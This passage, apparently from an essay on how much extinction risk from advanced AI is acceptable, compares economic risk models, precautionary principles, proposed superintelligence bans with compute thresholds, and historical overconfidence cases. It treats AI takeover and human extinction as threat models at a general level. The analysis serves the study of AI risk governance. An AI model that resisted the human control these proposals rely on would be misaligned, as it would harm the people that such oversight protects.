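Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, come out much closer to the cautious end. They study transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than humans, and they break the chance of disaster ("p(doom)") into four probabilities:

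p(doom) = p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>p<sub>3</sub> + p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>3</sub>)p<sub>4</sub>

Here p<sub>1</sub> is the chance that such AI arrives, p<sub>2</sub> the chance that it then takes over the main decisions in society, and p<sub>3</sub> the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start. p<sub>4</sub> is the chance that an AI with good goals later goes wrong and people can't correct it. If all four are one half, p(doom) is about 19 per cent. The second half of the formula covers the danger, missing from Jones's single gamble, that an AI that seems safe at launch could cause extinction decades later.

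Growiec and Prettner then ask what a benevolent planner would do. With a realistic degree of risk aversion, the planner would pay a great deal to prevent extinction, and might decide not to develop transformative AI at all if the risk can't be eliminated. The result reverses only if well-being can grow without limit, much as Jones's cut-offs jump when γ falls to 1. Their basic measure of welfare counts consumption and the chance that humanity survives, but includes no separate gain from longer individual lives, the benefit that most raised the acceptable risk in Jones's table.

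### Whether future people count

Bostrom's 2026 paper takes a person-affecting view, which here means that only the interests of people now alive count. His earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) took an impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live later. It concluded that reducing existential risk (the risk of permanently destroying humanity's potential) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

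The claim seems less strange if a good future could last for billions of years. If it would last one billion, a delay of 10 million years would shorten it by 1 per cent, which equals the expected loss from one percentage point of extinction risk. For a longer future, the delay matters even less. Häggström recalls Bostrom's similar claim from 2013 that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives.

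The old and new positions don't strictly contradict each other, since they concern the interests of different people, and Bostrom says he has left the impersonal analysis for future work. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste and then, if anyone objects, say he was only exploring one perspective. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for choosing which perspective to publish first. A reader who cares whether humanity has descendants can't adopt the 97 per cent figure as a personal cut-off.

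Counting future people doesn't always favour caution, however. Jones gave the future much more weight in his singularity case, with γ at 2. If AI didn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because extinction would destroy more of what people valued. If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation would live longer too. In his simpler example, AI permanently doubles lifespans, so twice as many people are alive at any time. A planner who just adds up everyone's well-being would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of extinction for this.

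Jones's model and Bostrom's 2003 argument give such different results largely because they compare different options. In Jones's model, people who refuse the gamble never get the longer lives, and neither do their descendants. In Bostrom's argument, refusing only postpones the benefits, and a delay takes little away from a long future. Future generations are therefore a strong reason for caution if the same benefits will still be available later at a lower risk. People now alive lose much more by waiting, and how long they should wait requires a separate calculation.

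### Who gains, and who agreed

A worldwide average life expectancy obscures large differences in how long people have left to live. Suppose a successful launch gave everyone another 20 years. By Bostrom's formula, a person with eight years left would gain on average at any risk below about 71 per cent, but a person with 60 years left would gain only if the risk were below 25 per cent. Bostrom acknowledges such conflicts. He expects an earlier launch to be better for the old, the sick and the poor, who have less to lose or more to gain, and a later one to be better for the young and comfortable. He adds that the best launch date would be earlier if policy gave extra weight to the worst off, as some theories of justice require.

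Jones finds the same pattern with money. Extra consumption benefits a poor person far more than a rich one, so poor people would accept a greater risk. But the poor would benefit only if the gains reached them. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, and that participants in a successful launch might make disproportionate profits, but he leaves these questions aside.

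The comparison with surgery fails on consent, because a heart patient can refuse the operation. Häggström finds Bostrom's silence on consent shockingly elitist. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A majority vote would still expose billions of people to a risk they had voted against, but it would take the decision away from the few people who stand to profit most.

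Ordinary cost-benefit analysis partly answers this objection. It starts from what people are willing to pay to avoid a risk, so their own attitudes have some influence on the result, although the analysis doesn't require their consent.

### What it is worth paying to reduce the risk

American government agencies estimate how much people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, using evidence such as what people pay for smoke alarms or the extra wages workers get for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and $10 million is a typical American figure.

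This standard figure implies that avoiding a catastrophe is worth very large sums. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death would be worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's yearly economic output (GDP) per person. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of a year's GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

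How much to spend on AI safety also depends on how far the spending reduces the risk. In his main case, Jones assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction over ten years. He assumes that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade, which would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. This calculation counts only people now alive. If he adds future people equal in number to the present population, the best level of spending rises to 29.5 per cent of GDP.

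Nobody knows the true values, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values, letting the initial risk vary between 0 and 2 per cent. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 per cent, but it was zero in about a third of the simulations because the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective to be worthwhile. In Gilson's (2026) article for Stanford's business school, Jones says he can't name the right amount but that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". His modelling suggests at least 1 per cent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

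Jones's two papers are compatible, because a risk can be worth taking and still be worth reducing. Someone who would accept a 4.9 per cent chance of extinction for faster growth should still pay to make it smaller. British safety regulators likewise expect a nuclear operator to spend money on reducing risk even when its plant's risk is already below the upper limit. In Jones's calculation, safety spending can also be too high. In his main case, spending 30 per cent of GDP would buy too little extra safety to justify what people would give up, and if safety spending barely reduces the risk, any amount would be too much.

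Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the same method to a wider set of dangers. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use published estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI to put the chance of one at about 1.85 per cent over the next decade. This implies that an American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

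They propose a package of measures for the United States that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that it would cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation uses deliberately unfavourable values:

- expected American lives saved: about 181,500
- value at $7 million each, the lowest figure that the Department of Transportation uses: $1.27 trillion
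- value after discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years: $646 billion

The package passes a cost-benefit test, and about four-fifths of the benefit goes to Americans alive today. Under the assumptions Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the package would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure by asking the reader to imagine 1,000 versions of the present world and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. The figure isn't a measurement, though it sounds modest. On their unfavourable values, the package would fail the cost-benefit test if it cut the risk by less than about 0.06 points. The calculation also provides little information about AI in particular, because they expect AI safety and governance to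 receive at most $10 billion of the budget and most of the rest to go to preventing pandemics.

Even so, the argument removes a common reason for doing little, the belief that only people with unusual concern for the distant future should pay to prevent catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley want governments to set aside the overwhelming value that some philosophers give to future generations. A government that acted on that value would have to demand extreme sacrifices from people today for tiny reductions in risk, perhaps by holding back cures and consumer goods, and voters would not accept that. Cost-benefit analysis justifies much more protection than governments now provide, but it also sets a limit on how much is justified.

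### The criterion applied to the example

In the invented example, the fixed limit ruled out the release, but a risk-benefit criterion permits it because the 2,000 lives saved exceed the 1,000 expected deaths by 1,000.

The criterion also permits the model that would save a million lives, which the limit forbade. The advertising model, which the limit allowed, would cause about 91 deaths in expectation. If a life is valued at $10 million, the developer may release the model only if the advertisements are worth more than about $900 million to society.

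Under this criterion, the developer still has duties even when release is permitted. A safeguard that cut the risk tenfold would prevent 900 expected deaths, so it would be worth adding at any cost up to $9 billion. Requiring it at a higher cost would be excessive caution.

In all of these results, a death in the catastrophe counts the same as any other death. A developer might instead give each of these deaths more weight, because losing a million people at once also breaks up the families and institutions that survivors depend on. If each counts more than double, the expected harm exceeds the 2,000 lives saved, and the release fails the same criterion.

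## Precautionary principles

A fixed limit and a risk-benefit criterion lead to opposite conclusions about the hypothetical model, but both rely on the developer's estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Precautionary principles are meant for cases where nobody can reliably estimate that chance. Under these principles, a developer can't defend a release just by pointing out that the danger is unproven.

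### From German law to the European Commission

The precautionary principle emerged in German law in the 1970s, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015), and later entered environmental treaties and the European Union's Maastricht Treaty. Its best-known wording comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. A government can still reject a measure that would cost too much for what it achieves.

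The Wingspread Statement, which a meeting of scholars and activists drew up in 1998, goes further. Under it, precautionary measures "should be taken" when an activity threatens to harm health or the environment, even if scientists haven't fully established some of the causes and effects. The harm no longer has to be serious or irreversible, the reference to cost is gone, and taking precautions is a duty.

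The European Commission's 2000 communication turned the precautionary principle into a procedure for officials. They should examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, review their measures as new data come in, and decide who must produce the missing evidence. A total ban may be out of proportion to a potential risk, but in certain cases it is "the sole possible response", according to EMFs.info's *Extracts from the Summary of the EU Communication on the precautionary principle*. This procedure gives officials grounds for relaxing a precaution later, which the Wingspread wording doesn't.

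The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* notes that the precautionary principle has no universally accepted definition. People who argue about it are therefore often arguing about different rules.

### Three adjustable parts

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel breaks every version of the principle into a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution. He formulates the versions in the last three rows of the table.

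| Version | Harm | Evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage | Short of full scientific certainty | Don't postpone cost-effective measures for lack of certainty |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Harm to health or the environment | Some causal links not fully established | Take precautionary measures |
| Possibility version | Irreversible harm | It might happen | Ban the activity |
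| Plausibility version | Catastrophe | A scientifically plausible mechanism | Phase out or significantly restrict the activity |
| Evidence version | Irreversible harm | Some scientific evidence | Use an alternative, if feasible |

The possibility version of the precautionary principle would ban almost any frontier model, because nobody can show that irreversible harm is impossible, whereas the evidence version might require only that a hospital use a specialised diagnostic program instead of a general-purpose model.

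Most defenders of precautionary principles require a minimum level of evidence, so that a merely imaginable disaster doesn't count. Hopster lists several names for this minimum, including an "anti-paranoia requirement". People disagree about whether an AI takeover is merely imaginable, so where the minimum is set can decide whether the principle applies to it.

### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

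Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family whose taxi reaches a canal bridge as the bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap. This would save five minutes, but anyone sane would decline because there is a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

The maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, leads to the same conclusion. Jumping could end in death, while waiting would at worst cause a short delay. But maximin ignores probability, so it would also forbid jumping if the chance of a crash were one in a billion, and if applied everywhere it would rule out most taxi rides.

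*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* gives two justifications for focusing on the worst case. The first is ambiguity aversion, the view that people who can't assign precise probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The second is risk avoidance, which gives worse outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known. Ambiguity aversion fits the precautionary principle better, since the principle is about missing knowledge.

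The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that maximin is reasonable only in a restricted set of cases, which form the core of the precautionary principle. In Steel's summary, there are four conditions:

- Nobody knows anything about the probabilities of the outcomes.
- The precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe.
- The precaution costs very little.
- Every alternative to the precaution may end in catastrophe.

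Gardiner also counts only realistic outcomes. He adapted the conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls, who judged what people lose by choosing the safe option by how much they care about gains beyond what it guarantees. The taxi case meets all of these conditions except the one about probabilities, since the passengers know the odds.

AI meets these conditions less well, though superintelligence nearly meets the one on probabilities. In a 2023 survey, 38 per cent of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 per cent or more. But these estimates are opinions about an event with no track record, and a decision-maker could reasonably set them aside. Many experts also accept that building superintelligence may end in catastrophe.

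Whether the precaution would work depends on who takes it. According to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States alone paused. One developer's restraint may well not prevent anything, then. A worldwide ban would be more likely to work, but it could still fail if a government cheated.

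Of the conditions in Gardiner's core precautionary principle, AI is furthest from meeting the one that precaution must sacrifice little. Bostrom's argument for haste is that superintelligence might save many people who would otherwise die waiting for it. Delay sacrifices little only for someone who cares little about that gain, or who thinks that a delay of some decades matters little to humanity as a whole. A seriously ill person has no reason to take either view. The principle therefore gives some support to a worldwide ban on superintelligence, but not to withholding a medical model of ordinary ability.

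Steel objects that the conditions make the decision too easy, because almost every decision rule recommends a precaution that requires little sacrifice and is certain to prevent a catastrophe. Gardiner hoped to work outwards from the core to harder cases, but the core gives little indication of which rule to follow when the precaution requires a large sacrifice or is unreliable. *There is no core to precaution* makes the more basic objection that no single decision rule can capture the variety of precautionary practices in navigation.

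### When a precaution is dangerous too

Critics of the precautionary principle often argue that its weak versions are trivial, because no reasonable person demands certainty before taking precautions, and that its strong versions are self-contradictory, because precautions carry risks of their own.

The Rio wording is less trivial for AI than the charge suggests, because some critics of AI regulation do want to wait until regulators know more about distant threats. Under that wording, limited knowledge would not be a valid reason to wait.

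In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle contradicts itself. He says it leads "in no direction at all" because it forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. For example, it would forbid a pesticide that may cause cancer, but it would also forbid banning the pesticide if the ban may cause a famine. Sunstein thinks people miss the contradiction because they tend to focus on one danger at a time.

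Steel considers several replies and finds most of them inadequate. Requiring a minimum standard of evidence doesn't help when the dangers of the precaution meet that standard too. Another philosopher, Per Sandin, suggests applying the principle only to the danger at issue. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics is taking a precaution against infection, and resistant bacteria are a separate matter. Steel answers that nobody deciding how surgeons should use antibiotics could justify ignoring resistance. Saying that the duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to prevent it doesn't help either, because a government that imposes a harmful regulation is causing harm.

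Steel's solution is to make proportionality precise by dividing it into two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against that precaution. Efficiency means preferring the less costly precautions among those that pass this test. He adds a general rule that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction, so officials can't avoid a decision by comparing costs forever.

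Under the plausibility version in the table, a worldwide ban on advanced AI could fail the consistency test. There is arguably a plausible mechanism by which AI could cause a catastrophe, which would justify restricting AI. But if governments were prepared to enforce the ban by force, there might also be a plausible mechanism by which the ban led to a major war, which would justify restricting the ban. Supporters could raise the standard of evidence until the war scenario no longer met it, but they would have to show that the AI scenario still did. Mandatory testing before release would pass more easily, because it is hard to see how testing requirements could start a war.

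This answers Sunstein by showing that caution can go too far when a precaution is as dangerous as the threat by the same standard, or when a cheaper precaution is available. It helps less with a precaution that causes no catastrophe but wastes a great deal of money. Steel says the response should correspond to the plausibility and severity of the threat, but consistency and efficiency alone don't determine how much is too much when no cheaper option exists. Another philosopher, Christian Munthe, centres his own account on this price of precaution.

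### Ruin

In a 2014 paper about genetically modified crops, the essayist and former trader Nassim Taleb and four co-authors proposed a narrower principle. They reserve it for ruin, a loss that can't be recovered. They have in mind harm that spreads through a whole system and could end human life. A gambler who loses everything can't win it back in a later round, so average winnings per round are a poor guide to how long the gambler can keep playing.

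If each step carries an independent chance p of ruin, the chance of surviving n steps is

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If each step carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin, the chance of survival is about one half after 700 steps and less than 1 per cent after 5,000. Any fixed risk per step, however small, brings the chance of survival towards zero as the steps continue. Taleb and his co-authors conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't apply to ruin, because no finite benefit makes up for it. They leave local harms to ordinary risk management, which also answers part of Sunstein's objection. Their principle doesn't forbid crossing a road, for example, because doing so can kill a pedestrian but not everyone.

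The formula assumes that the risk never falls. If the first step carries a risk of 1 in 1,000 and each later step carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 1 in 500 however many steps follow. Someone who expects AI safety to improve quickly can therefore accept the mathematics and still favour going ahead. The sequence of risky steps may also end, if a later system makes the world permanently safer. Refusing every step doesn't guarantee survival either, if humanity faces ruin from other causes while it waits. The argument is strongest against a policy of taking the same gamble indefinitely, and much weaker against a single gamble with a lasting benefit.

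### Peterson's impossibility results

Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle contradicts itself. The philosopher Martin Peterson raised a different objection in 2006, that the principle conflicts with other things people want from a rational choice. The dispute is about whether a large enough benefit can ever compensate for a greater chance of catastrophe.

Peterson looked for a rule so weak that every supporter of precaution would accept it. If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, choose the other, provided that the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely. ("Fatal" here just means bad enough to trigger the principle.) He then added three conditions:

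- **Dominance:** do not prefer an act if another gives at least as good a result whatever happens.
- **Total order:** the decision-maker can rank all acts consistently.
- **The Archimedean condition:** some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly balances a given worsening of the prospects among non-fatal ones.

The rule and the three conditions cannot all hold. Peterson concluded that the precautionary principle can't serve as a rule for choosing between acts, though it might still guide what people believe.

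Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepts that Peterson's argument is valid but rejects its premises. One objection is that Peterson assumes decision-makers can list the possible outcomes. Precaution is often most important when they can't, as with the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer. Another is that the Archimedean condition begs the question, since anyone who thinks some outcomes are too bad to trade against ordinary benefits will reject it.

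Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection is that Peterson's rule compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. He imagines a leaking nuclear plant that can be repaired in two ways. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the first method kills the repair team if one particular fault is present, which has a 10 per cent chance. The second kills the team if any of five other faults is present, each with a 5 per cent chance, and only one fault can be present at a time. The rule compares 10 per cent with 5 and picks the second method, which no sensible advocate of precaution would choose, because its total chance of killing the team is 25 per cent.

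Peterson (2017) replied in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* that he could answer each objection, and Boyer-Kassem (2017) stood by the objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*. Stewart (2025) has since shown in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* that the conflict arises under far weaker assumptions, which don't require decision-makers to be able to compare all outcomes or all likelihoods. A contradiction follows if, for even one pair of acts with the same possible outcomes, the act that is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe is still acceptable.

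A supporter of precaution can hold that no benefit justifies a slightly higher, non-negligible chance of catastrophe, but must then turn down a cure for every cancer if it carries that risk. Most people would accept some trade-off at that point, and so give up a strict precautionary rule.

Stewart suggests applying expected-value reasoning first and precaution second. A decision-maker who can't settle on one probability first works out which options have the highest expected value under at least one reasonable probability, and discards the rest. They then use precaution to choose among the remaining options. Under this procedure, a precaution is excessive if it has a lower expected value than the alternative under every reasonable probability, regardless of its worst case.

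### The case for banning superintelligence

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. More than 71,000 people have signed. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the first signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

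The statement is stricter than the Rio or Wingspread wording because it specifies the precaution, a prohibition, and puts the burden of proof on those who want to build. It applies only to AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Its two conditions set out when the ban should end, but not how many scientists make a consensus or how to measure public support. The benefits that people forgo during the ban count only if they influence public support.

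Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a fuller case for a ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. A risk-benefit criterion would be enough to forbid a project that is almost certain to kill everyone, so a precautionary principle matters mainly for readers who are less sure of their argument.

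The book's online supplement, *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, responds to those readers by arguing that AI may pass a critical threshold without warning, for example when it becomes able to automate AI research inside a laboratory. Chimpanzee brains closely resemble human brains but are about a quarter of the size, and nobody looking at them could have told at what point such brains would become capable of reaching the moon. AI engineers also can't predict a new system's specific abilities before they run it. People who wait for certainty may therefore get it too late. This is a good argument against waiting for proof, but it doesn't show where to stop, since an unknown threshold could be one step away or a hundred.

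Scher and colleagues, at the same institute, describe what a ban would involve. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Anyone with more than 16 advanced AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

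The coalition would also restrict some research. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling threefold each year. Without limits on research, inspectors would have to track ever smaller collections of chips and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues call this restriction regrettable but can't see how a ban could last without it.

They acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up beneficial AI capabilities, imposing costs on industry and creating some openings for authoritarian abuse. They judge these drawbacks smaller than the danger of racing to superintelligence, partly because controlling it could give one to ten people unmatched power. Here they weigh risks against one another, as Steel's consistency test requires. Elsewhere they argue like supporters of a fixed limit, calling a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable and comparing it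 with the far smaller risks the nuclear industry must control.

The halt could last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include a research field that has been solving alignment problems for years, agreement among experts that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Because the halt forbids building a superintelligence to test the methods on, the evidence would have to come from weaker systems. Scher and colleagues leave it to world leaders to weigh the risks and benefits of different lengths of halt, so deciding when it has lasted too long still depends on something like a risk-benefit criterion.

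### One release or all of them

Häggström uses his taxi case to argue that leading developers act impermissibly, but he does not propose a number for the risk they may take. A one in a million chance of killing everyone implies 8,000 expected deaths. He finds that disturbing but is reluctant to rely on multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk that a person would accept from AI that person's "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2 per cent, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers.

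Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model, because if every release carried a 2 per cent chance of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. He thinks the present risk is far above anything acceptable and that developers should have to show otherwise before they deploy a system. The taxi analogy makes the decision look easier than it is, because the passengers would gain only five minutes. A closer analogy would include a patient who may die unless they reach the hospital.

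Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues that the precautionary principle has a related weakness, because it may not require a ban on dangerous AI research, or even permit one. She is responding to a paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne on "survival stories", or ways humanity might avoid destruction by AI. In one such story, a cultural plateau, societies ban dangerous AI research.

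Her reason is that the principle doesn't specify how many decisions to judge together. Each release may add too little risk to trigger precaution, so its benefits favour going ahead, even though the combined risk of all the releases may far exceed the trigger level. A decision-maker who sees the total approaching that level still has little reason to refuse the next model, because the level is vague and one more small step doesn't seem to matter.

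The problem is worst for harms that build up across society. Vredenburgh compares them to a financial crisis, in which banks become more fragile for years until one shock brings many of them down. No single bank's decision would have looked catastrophic. She doubts that politicians will choose a broad enough scope to justify a ban, given how they have handled climate change.

Governments could avoid the inconsistency by capping the total risk from all developers and counting each release's risk toward the cap, as in Campos and colleagues' risk budget. But they would then need risk estimates, which a precautionary principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

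### The principle applied to the example

Maximin forbids releasing the hypothetical model because the worst result of release is a million deaths, while the worst result of withholding it is 2,000. It would forbid release even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion. It would also do so if the model were certain to save 900,000 lives when no catastrophe occurred, since 900,000 deaths are still less bad than a million.

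Suppose that withholding the model could also lead to a million deaths, perhaps in a pandemic that it would have helped doctors contain. The worst outcomes are then equally bad, so maximin does not favor either choice, even if one outcome is a thousand times more likely than the other. If the pandemic could kill 1.1 million people, maximin would require releasing the model.

Steel's approach handles this case better. Under the plausibility version, release and outright withholding may each lead to a catastrophe by a plausible mechanism, so withholding fails the consistency test. The developer could instead give the model only to hospitals and public health agencies, under close monitoring, which might reduce both dangers and keep many of the medical benefits. Taleb and his co-authors would leave the case to ordinary risk management unless the catastrophe could spread to everyone, because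 a million deaths would be a terrible loss but not ruin in their sense.

The result of Stewart's two-step procedure depends on how uncertain the estimated chance of catastrophe is. Leaving the pandemic aside, releasing the model has the higher expected value if that chance is below 1 in 500. If reasonable estimates run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, each option is best under some of them, and withholding the model is the precautionary choice. If they run only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, release is best under all of them, and withholding the model would be excessively cautious.

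## Warnings against overconfidence

A precautionary principle considers how serious a harm would be and how much evidence there is for it, while an overconfidence warning is about the person judging the harm and gives others a reason to discount that person's estimates. In the invented example, a critic who knows nothing about the catastrophe can still object to the developer's figure of 1 in 1,000 by pointing out how often people in the developer's position have been wrong.

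Precaution and warnings against overconfidence often support the same decision, but neither requires the other. A decision-maker who admits to knowing very little may still need a precautionary principle, and a builder can be overconfident about something harmless, such as finishing a bridge on time.

### Jonas, Jasanoff and Price

The philosopher Hans Jonas published *The Imperative of Responsibility* in German in 1979. His central rule is that people should act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life" (quoted in Bertrand Guillaume, 2019, *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*). Jonas thought that modern technology had extended the effects of human action further than anyone could foresee, so he wanted people to give more weight to the bad forecast when forecasts differ. He used the term "heuristics of fear" for this approach,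 in which people should imagine and fear what they can't know.

*Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) reports that many scholars credit Jonas with laying the foundation for the precautionary principle, though he never used the term. Guillaume sees a large difference between the principle and Jonas's view. Officials who apply the principle adjust their measures as science advances, whereas Jonas believed that the uncertainty would never go away. He also thought that a disaster didn't have to be likely to deserve attention. This makes it hard to say when someone following Jonas could stop adding precautions, because a worse forecast is nearly always available.

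Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and public policy at Harvard, calls risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis "technologies of hubris" in *Technologies of Humility* (2003). She argues that analysts who use them concentrate on what they can measure and become too sure that they have covered everything. Toxicologists, for example, kept refining their tests of single chemicals although people are normally exposed to many at once. The results of these methods also look objective, so the public rarely gets to debate the value judgements behind them.

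Experts may not correct these faults even after a disaster. In 1984, an American-designed chemical plant in Bhopal, India, released gas that killed thousands of people. The chemical industry then improved its accounting and its communication about risk, but Jasanoff writes that it developed no new way to assess what happens when a company moves a technology into a very different industrial culture.

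Jasanoff proposes "technologies of humility" to complement these methods, built around four questions: what is the purpose, who will be hurt, who benefits, and how can we know? For the hypothetical medical model, the first question might lead people to ask why the developer is considering general release if hospitals could use the model under supervision. The second and third would highlight that the patients and the possible victims are different people. Jasanoff wants citizens to discuss such questions while a technology is still in development. She admits that public participation doesn't always improve decisions and can inflame a dispute, and she calls her proposals untested. They would give a decision-maker better information, but no rule for deciding.

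In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He is responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Price concludes that people who dismiss the danger from AI carry a heavier burden of proof than people who raise it, and he asks whether those who dismiss it have realistically estimated the chance that they are wrong.

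One objection is that this would prohibit almost anything that someone claims could cause a big enough disaster. Price answers that decision-makers have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. He could also say that a low bar for investigating a danger doesn't imply a low bar for banning its source.

But Price also suggests a fixed limit on the risk itself. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he offers this rate as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. It is unclear what corresponds to a flight, and one in 10 million per model would be far stricter than one in 10 million per use.

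### The Shuttle and Castle Bravo

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* exploded after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist who helped investigate the accident, reports in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates at NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher figures and the managers the very low ones. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one, but it lost a second, *Columbia*, in 2003.

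Estimates for the shuttle's main engines differed just as much:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA engineers at the Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The outsider gave the highest figure, and the manufacturer's engineers were much more optimistic than NASA's. This fits the idea that people with more at stake trust a machine more, but four estimates are too few to prove it.

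Feynman also shows how the confidence grew. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The designers hadn't expected erosion. On one flight it reached a third of a ring's radius. A ring in a test had failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compares this to a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam, where the design has failed even though the bridge is still standing. Officials treated each safe return as evidence that the next flight would be safe, which he likens to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

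The evening before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, argued that it was too cold to fly. Their managers at first recommended a delay, but overruled the engineers after NASA officials objected, as Price recounts.

The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test of March 1, 1954 predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that the designers understood the relevant physics, but their model of the reactions omitted lithium-7, an ingredient that contributed most of the energy.

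NASA's managers could have gotten a better estimate from their own engineers. At Castle Bravo, the experts' model was wrong, so listening to them would not have helped. A wider safety zone might have helped, because it protects people even when nobody knows what the mistake is.

### What lists of disasters leave out

Writers who warn of hubris often list cases like these. Such lists are poor evidence of how often confident people are wrong, because they omit confident people who were right, such as an engineer whose rocket worked. They usually omit mistaken warnings too.

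In some famous cases of overconfidence, the sceptics were wrong and the builders were right that a technology would work. Admiral William Leahy, who headed the American armed forces' staff at the end of the Second World War, said of the atomic bomb: "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, points out that Leahy was technically competent, and that the bomb would seem impossible to anyone who didn't know the new physics.

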